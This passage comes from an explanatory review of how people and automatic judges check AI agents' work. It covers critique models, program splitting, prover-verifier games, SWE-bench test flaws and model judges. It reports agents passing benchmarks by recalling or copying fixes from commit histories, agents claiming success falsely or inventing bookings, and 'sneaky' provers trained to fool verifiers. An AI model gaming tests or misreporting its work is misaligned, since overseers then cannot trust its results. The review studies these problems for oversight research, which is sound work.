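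Critiques made no significant difference in the most direct test of accuracy. In the experiment where contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct program from a pair, McAleese and colleagues also showed some of them a critique of each program. The researchers suspect that the critiques didn't help because they had sampled many programs to find pairs this difficult but generated only one critique per program.

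In a similar, more recent experiment by Rosset and colleagues, annotators judging agent runs could revise their verdicts after reading a verifier's reasoning, but the experiment didn't establish which of the changed verdicts were right.

### Splitting a program into parts

Breaking up tangled programs, such as those in the experiment where training raised approval of wrong work, might make their errors easier to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tried this with programs written by GPT-4. Wen and Zhong also led the approval experiment.

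A language model rewrites the program as a set of small functions, each with a description of what it does. The researchers run both versions on the test cases and redo the rewrite if the outputs differ, so the new version normally keeps the old one's bugs.

To find out which ways of splitting help, Wen and colleagues had people repair split programs and recorded the share of tests each program passed as the work went on. The score of a split is the area under that curve:

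score = ∫ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

A split that lets someone fix the program in ten minutes scores higher than one that lets them fix it in forty. The researchers then gave language models five pairs of better and worse splits as examples, along with people's comments on them.

They tested the result on 30 contest problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. The 30 programmers included 11 experts, six of whom had won medals in national or international contests.

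| | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that experts fully repaired | 56.7% | 90% |
| Programs that non-experts fully repaired | 30% | 63.3% |
| Time for non-experts' repairs to pass 68% of tests on average | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

The gains came mostly from hard problems. On problems that non-experts could fix in under 25 minutes, splitting barely helped.

In one example, the rewritten program had separate functions for two special cases, empty piles and equal piles. Seeing these side by side led people to notice that a third was missing.

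These effects on performance are large, but participants were repairing programs that were all wrong. A rater has to decide whether an agent's work needs repair, and the study doesn't show how many wrong programs a rater would accept after reading the split version. Wen and colleagues also didn't test programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, so we don't know whether splitting would have exposed the wrong programs in the approval experiment.

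When people compared two splits without doing the repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. A developer who chose between rating tools by asking raters which looked more helpful could easily choose the wrong one.

### Choosing the test that matters

Raters who test programs by hand tend to choose simple inputs that many wrong programs handle correctly. A computer can search for inputs that are just as simple but give different results for right and wrong programs. Zhong, Snell and colleagues used this idea in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) to let people judge database queries they couldn't read.

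One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. The query looks plausible even to an expert. But suppose a tiny database includes Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", and anyone looking at the database can see that neither Alice has both pets.

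The method first has Codex, a code model from OpenAI, write many queries for each request. The method keeps the 16 most frequent distinct queries and treats their frequencies as probabilities of being correct. A search program generates random databases, looks for one on which the likely queries give different outputs, and deletes rows to make it small. A person then picks the right output, and the method updates the probabilities using Bayes' theorem.

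Suppose query A starts at 60% and query B at 40%, and the person can choose A's output, B's output or "none of the above". The method initially assumes that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so they pick the correct query's output with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the other query's with probability 0.1. If somebody picks B's output, the probability that B is correct becomes

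(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

Eleven university students with no experience with the query language judged 240 requests. Two or three students judged each request, and each of them answered about two questions on it, using databases with an average of eight rows.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice correct | Correct after students' answers | Original expert labels correct | Correct query among the candidates |
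|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students matched the experts overall, although the experts had worked without a list of candidates. The comparison depends on a corrected answer key, which two of the researchers made by using their own tool and changing 61 of the 240 expert labels. This might have favoured the tool's interpretations of requests, though the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

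Zhong and colleagues' method gives people evidence and lets them judge what the request means. But it can't find a mistake that every candidate makes, because no input will make the candidates disagree. It also depends on somebody knowing the right output, and some students complained about questions that needed tedious sums, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to run two patches for the same issue and show the rater a small case in which they behave differently. This should work for a feature with visible behaviour, such as the delivery charge on an order of £49.50, but it would be much harder for changes that affect many parts of a project.

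### Training models to write checkable answers

The aids described so far either leave the answer as it is or rewrite it afterwards. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead trained a model to write answers that are easier to check, using grade-school maths problems.

They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, began to solve the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on, most of all on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't by itself keep solutions readable, although it limited the rise in false positives in Wen and colleagues' approval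 experiment.

Their alternative is a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In each round:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds. The researchers know the right answers, so it can learn from its mistakes.
2. The prover trains in two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

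The sneaky role exposes weaknesses in the verifier, which can then learn to recognise those tricks in the next round. In theory, the game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write. Soundness is much stricter than a low false positive rate on ordinary work because it covers errors designed to get past the verifier. Real models don't fully meet either condition, so the researchers looked for improvement towards them.

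Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as easy to judge. It still solved fewer than the model trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid this loss by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate explanation for the reader.

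Contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes became more subtle with each round. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that solutions that fool a small model can also fool a person in a hurry, which makes the small model useful as a stand-in for human raters.

The method needs training problems with known answers, and developers who have those can already measure correctness without raters. It would be most useful if the habit of writing checkable solutions carried over to problems without known answers, which the experiment didn't test. Agents might also lose more accuracy when trained this way, since a 100-step run is harder to explain clearly than an arithmetic problem.

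### Better displays of agent runs

Other tools reorganise the agent's log without changing the agent. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls, shows how long each part of a run took, and gives quick access to the files the agent produced.

Eight people answered questions about one agent run using AgentGUI and about another using an existing dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they averaged with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Average accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). One participant scored 50% with the dashboard, and without that session the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

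The questions asked what the agent had done, such as how it had spent its time or which files it had written, and participants received guidance on where to look. The study therefore shows that people can find facts in a log faster, but participants did not have to judge whether the agent's work was right. Even with AgentGUI, they took more than twenty minutes to answer the 14 or 15 questions about one run.

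*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj et al., 2026) presents a tool for labelling individual steps. The tool converts six log formats into a nested list of steps, and a language model can suggest questions and answer them before the person does. In the paper's example, a group of agents correctly names an actor, so a rater who sees only the answer would approve. But the steps show eight wasted search cycles and an agent confirming that the man was an actor even though its own reasoning had called him a software engineer.

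Step labels could help developers reward good steps or correct bad ones, but Huang and colleagues don't measure how accurately people label with Annotrace. They report that two models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (κ = 0.82), but that is too small a sample to show much, and two models can agree on a mistake. The model answers first, so a rater may be inclined to accept its answer. Annotrace records who gave each answer, so a developer could compare labels that people made with and without a suggestion.

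### AI reviewers at work

Companies already use AI code reviewers on a large scale, including the one that He and colleagues studied. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a GitHub post claiming that its Copilot assistant has done 60 million code reviews.

It is less clear how much model-written code reviews help. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports a survey in which expert developers at the telecoms company assessed reviews of ten pieces of code. They criticised reviews that were irrelevant, completely wrong or too wordy, including some that named the wrong variable types.

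*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of about 4,000 model-written code-review comments from the software company Atlassian with 1,000 human comments from open-source projects. The model commented more on bugs and maintainability, and people commented more on design. Part of this difference may be because the comments covered different code. If the pattern holds generally, AI reviewers could take over some of the bug-hunting that people do badly in a hurry. But counting comments or asking developers what they think of them doesn't show how many bugs a reviewer catches with and without the tool.

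### False confidence and shared blind spots

The main objection to these aids is that they can make people more confident without making them more accurate. With Microsoft's redesigned interface, participants were barely more accurate but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Critiques could have the same effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code, or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the verdict.

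A helper model may also miss the mistakes that the model it checks tends to make. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the study started from the same partly trained model. People had either inserted or already caught the bugs used to test CriticGPT, so the results don't show how well it finds mistakes that a model makes and a rater overlooks.

How much this matters depends on the overlap. Suppose a rater alone misses 50% of errors and a critic misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss

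0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

If the rater also misses everything the critic misses, 30% of errors go undetected. Training on the assisted verdicts would discourage only the errors that one of them catches, so the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that neither can detect.

There is some evidence that models of the same family often make different mistakes when they do different jobs. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. This makes sense if recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. McAleese and colleagues trained both critics and models that classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

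A model can recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closes as models get larger. A rater who sees only the written critique won't benefit from anything the model left out of it.

Another approach is to train the helper against deliberate attempts to fool it, as in the prover-verifier game. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute became harder to fool over the rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover trained to fool it could predict its mistakes, and one with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable. The researchers caution that poor settings might explain both failures. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model can check a copy's work well because the two are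 equally able.

Helpers can also argue against each other. Kirchner and colleagues cite research in which human judges did better after hearing two sides debate than after hearing one adviser who might be wrong, but also a study in which debate between people didn't help judges who were short of time. Most of this research used reading-comprehension questions, where a debater can support a claim with a verified quotation from the text. It is harder to settle a claim about a 2,000-line patch by quoting from it.

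False confidence is less of a problem when the aid gives the rater something to check. A rater can test a critique like "try the folder /safedir-old" in seconds, but has to take "this looks insecure" on trust. If a testable bug is invented, the test won't show it, so the rater loses little time. This only works for errors that a short test can reveal, and a rater who confirms one small claim may still believe they have checked the whole program.

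Developers can test whether an aid works by mixing outputs with known errors into raters' ordinary queue, giving only some raters the aid, and comparing how often each group accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones. The errors should come from the agent itself, such as patches that pass a few quick tests but fail a full suite. The twenty-minute experiment at OpenAI was similar and found no clear benefit, but it used an early critic with one attempt per program. A current critic might do much better, though it would also have to find the mistakes that current models make.

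## Tests and automatic judges in place of raters

Developers can also use software instead of raters to judge whether an agent succeeded. For code, they usually run tests that the agent can't see. For work on a computer or phone, they can check the state the agent left behind, such as whether a setting has changed. Where neither is possible, another model can judge the trajectory. Developers can usually use these methods on every attempt during training. But people still have to write the tests, the checks and the judge's instructions, and a mistake in any of them affects every attempt scored with it.

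### Hidden tests

SWE-bench, a set of coding problems released in 2023, has a typical design, which OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem is an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. Its patch must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes after the fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else.

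These tests check whether the patch does what their author expected in the cases the author thought of. They miss mistakes in other cases, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the change is larger than necessary. They can also reject a correct patch if they require something the issue doesn't mention.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5 to 10% of these were still flawed.

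In February 2026, OpenAI reported a less favourable audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and a further 5.1% had other flaws.

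One problem asked for a diagram tool to read type annotations in Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a patch that solves the problem fails if it gives the function a different name. Another problem's description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the original developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three.

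OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 unaudited problems had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

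An independent audit described in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This figure doesn't include tasks whose tests are too lenient, which may explain part of the difference.

Lenient tests matter most for whether wrong work gets through, because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found this fault in 4.1%. Engineers who can take their time seem to notice missing tests that an automatic review overlooks.

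### Passing without solving the problem

A model can pass flawed tests because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

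The SWE-Bench Pro scores raise the same suspicion. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 65.9%. Lenient tests could add up to 9.4 points, which gives

65.9% + 9.4% = 75.3%

The remaining 5 points must come from tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. Using the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the remainder is 3.6 points. Some models may have guessed what the tests required from the project's conventions, so this isn't proof that they remembered the answers.

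An agent can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

A copied fix is correct, so a rater who approved it would be right about the code. But an agent rewarded for copying learns to look for existing answers, which won't help with a problem that nobody has solved. The two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a worse effect, because it rewarded incorrect programs.

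### Test results and maintainers' decisions

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with the judgment of human reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

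| Problem found by reviewers | The 4 patches that passed the tests | The 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

Documentation was also missing or inadequate in three of the four patches that passed. METR estimates that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

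These patches don't fit the worry that agents learn to make their work look extensive. An agent trained to impress a hurried rater would probably attach tests and documentation, but this one often left them out. Training that rewarded only passing tests would give it little reason to write either. Both projects have high standards, though, and METR's tests can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

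For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five AI models and 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore reports the models' results as a share of that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of

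34% ÷ 68% = 50%

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to solve the issue at all.

The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on 47 patches. The true rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

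METR also estimated how long a task can be, measured in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are less reliable than the gap in scores because most of the tasks were of similar length.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR also thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. But the comparison also favored the agents, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, based on a small check in which a valid patch had failed them for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's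 audit suggests that valid patches fail more often on hard problems, so the models' overall merge rates may be somewhat too low. This wouldn't change the finding about patches that passed.

### Checking the final state

Agents that use computers often produce no code to test, so an expert can instead write a program for each task that inspects the files, settings or databases after the agent finishes. Two widely used benchmarks, OSWorld-Verified for desktop computers and AndroidWorld for phones, work this way.

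A final-state check doesn't use the agent's report, so a false claim of success doesn't help the agent pass. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a check of the booking system would have revealed every invented booking. But a check covers only what its author thought to inspect. Rosset and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to compare shipping options for a vehicle part on two websites and put the part in the shopping cart. A check that only compared the agent's answer with the correct one would not have covered the cart.

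Cui and colleagues point out that such checks also take a lot of work to write and often fail on open-ended tasks or tasks with several valid solutions. They propose a verifier agent that can inspect the machine itself. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the tested agent did. If these aren't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the computer to find evidence.

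Their summary keeps the agent's observations and actions but drops its plans, so the verifier pays less attention to what the agent meant to do. But the observations still come from the agent and may be wrong.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the task | The same model verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, desktop | 55.9% in 28.5 steps | 83.1% in 17.4 steps |
| Success rate, phone | 62.1% in 23.6 steps | 93.1% in 16.5 steps |

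Cui and colleagues conclude that verifying a task is easier than doing it. Verifying took fewer steps, which supports this, but the success rates aren't directly comparable. A verifier chooses between two answers and could be right half the time by guessing, while an agent that guesses will almost never complete a task. The verifier also needs a machine in the state the agent left it, so it can't inspect recorded runs whose machines no longer exist.

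### How a model judge works

A model judge that reads the trajectory doesn't need access to the machine. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, published in April 2026, describes one that Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks and called the Universal Verifier. It works in several stages:

1. A language model turns the task into a list of separate requirements, without seeing what the agent did.
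2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It marks the requirements once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots. Differences can reveal claims that the agent made up.
4. It looks for harmful actions that nobody requested, then gives a process score and a separate verdict on the outcome.

Writing the requirements and grading the agent against them are separate steps because a model that did both at once tended to choose requirements the agent had met. Earlier versions also added requirements that weren't in the task. When the task was to find a concert and songs by the artists, one version took off points for missing ticket information. Requirements also can't depend on each other, or the agent would lose points several times for one early mistake.

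A run with 47 screenshots took about 65 calls to a language model. In return, the verifier rarely passed runs that people had failed.

| | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 140 in-house labels (κ) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Agreement with 106 labels from outside annotators (κ) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Runs failed by outside annotators that the verifier passed | 8% | 20% |
| Runs passed by outside annotators that the verifier failed | 31% | 29% |

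The outside labels are the better test because the researchers had used the in-house set while developing the verifier. When judging the outcomes of the same 106 runs, an older judge called WebVoyager, using GPT-4o, passed 60% of the runs that people had marked as failures. With the newer GPT-5.2, it passed 28%, compared with 8% for the verifier.

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's apparent success rate. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of runs by Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%.

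Rosset and colleagues explain that agreement was lower on process because judging it is more subjective. An annotator has to decide whether each step was reasonable and whether a failure was the agent's fault. For example, an agent loses process points for giving up after one failed attempt, and people can easily disagree about how hard it should have tried.

The verifier agreed with the outside annotators on process about as little as they agreed with each other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with an annotator's, compared with 0.62 between two annotators, so a judge could hardly have matched their labels much better.

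### Judges that believe the agent

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on the 1,019 labelled runs that remained in OSReward. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions throughout the run. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human label 89.7% of the time and passed 11% of failed runs.

On the 284 hardest runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, and it passed 30% of the failed runs. About 70% of these runs had failed, so a judge that rejected everything would have been about as accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 52%. Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, passed over 98% of the failed runs and would be almost useless as a source of reward on such tasks.

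In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues think judges rely too much on the agent's account of what it did. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point.

A false report of success can therefore fool a model judge much as it can fool a hurried rater. Judges need the agent's text to follow what happened, so removing it isn't a solution. Checking the machine's final state would be more useful where possible.

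Using more judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A vote among the three best scored about one point higher than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of runs, but a developer wouldn't know which one.

Judges were also poor at grading how well successful runs had gone. Annotators had given each of these runs one of two grades for how closely the agent's actions matched the user's intent. The best judge's accuracy, averaged over the two grades, was 58.7%, compared with 50% for a judge that always gave the same grade. Judges tended to give the higher grade whatever the agent had done. They were better at spotting wasted steps, which are easier to see in a log.

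Cost is another obstacle. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 with their small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B. Training the small judge raised the share of failed agent runs it caught in the hard set from 14.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the share of successful runs it accepted from 97.7% to 66.3%.

### Checking judges against flawed labels

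Researchers usually validate automatic judges by measuring agreement with human labels. This is circular because unreliable human verdicts were a reason to build the judges.

Suppose people label 1,000 runs as successes or failures and get 90% right. Three invented judges then label the same runs.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |
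| Makes 5% errors, unrelated to people's errors | 95% | 86% |
| Makes exactly the mistakes people made | 90% | 100% |

The middle figure is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

because the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would pick the least accurate of the three. Training a judge on the labels pushes it towards the same result, as does repeatedly adjusting its instructions until its agreement stops rising.

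Careful labelling reduces the problem. If people get 99% of the labels right, a faultless judge agrees with 99% of the labels, and a judge that copies every human mistake is still 99% accurate. But if the remaining mistakes are mostly convincing failures that people labelled as successes, they are probably the mistakes a model judge is most likely to share.

Judges and annotators may also agree because they work from the same instructions. The outside annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study saw the verifier's list of requirements before giving their first verdict. If the list left out something the user had asked for, the annotators and the verifier might both overlook it.

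The annotators then read the verifier's verdict and reasons, and agreement between their verdicts and the verifier's rose from a κ of 0.39 to 0.63. At least some of the verdicts they changed had probably been wrong. One annotator had accepted the car an agent picked as the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set the right search filters, although a cheaper car was visible in the results. But the higher agreement isn't independent evidence that the verifier is right, because the annotators had just read its reasons.

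When Sun and colleagues trained the judge OS-Shepherd, they had too little money for human labels on nearly 100,000 examples, so they used several strong judges and kept only runs on which almost all of them agreed. This filter removes runs where one judge makes an unusual mistake, but it keeps those where all the judges make the same mistake. By testing OS-Shepherd against human labels that weren't used in training, they showed that it accepted fewer false successes.

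### Labels that don't depend on a quick verdict

An independent recheck, by someone who has more time or better evidence and hasn't seen the earlier verdicts, is one way to show that both a judge and the original raters were wrong. The expert who rechecked AgentRewardBench found errors in roughly this way, though only among runs that annotators had accepted. A fair recheck would also include rejected runs and runs on which the judge and the annotators agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

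Running tests or checking a system's final state can also provide evidence of whether an agent succeeded. If an agent says it has placed an order and the shop's database has none, the run failed, regardless of what annotators thought. An order in the database is weaker evidence of success, because the agent may have paid the wrong price or entered the wrong address. Similarly, a patch that passes its tests may still be wrong in a case nobody tested.

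Someone also has to decide whether a test is valid. OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted reviewers counted different numbers of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so this isn't always obvious. But people make this judgment once per task, not once per attempt. If five engineers each spend an hour on one task, and a developer then uses its tests to score 10,000 attempts, that comes to

5 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 1.8 seconds of human time per attempt

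A company can check tests far more carefully than it can check individual outputs. The SWE-bench Verified audit shows that it may still need to recheck the tests when better models expose faults that three reviewers missed.

### What people still have to judge

Executable tests work best when someone can define success in advance. This is hard to do for whether an agent stayed within scope, because it might take too many unrequested actions to list. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that searches for such actions after the run, and they treat most of them as failures. But people may disagree about whether an agent that fixed a second bug it happened to find was being helpful or exceeding its instructions.

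The user's intent is often just as uncertain. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who asks for a table through one booking site won't mind if the agent books the same restaurant through another. Many users wouldn't, but someone with a voucher for the first site would. A rater who has never met the user has to guess, and so does a model judge.

Maintainability depends on what happens to the code later. A check can enforce a formatting rule or count the lines a patch adds, but a maintainer must also judge whether the design will make the next change harder. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously merged. Standards may have changed, or the original authors may have explained their choices in discussion. Whatever the cause, a model trained to predict one maintainer's verdict may learn preferences that another doesn't share.
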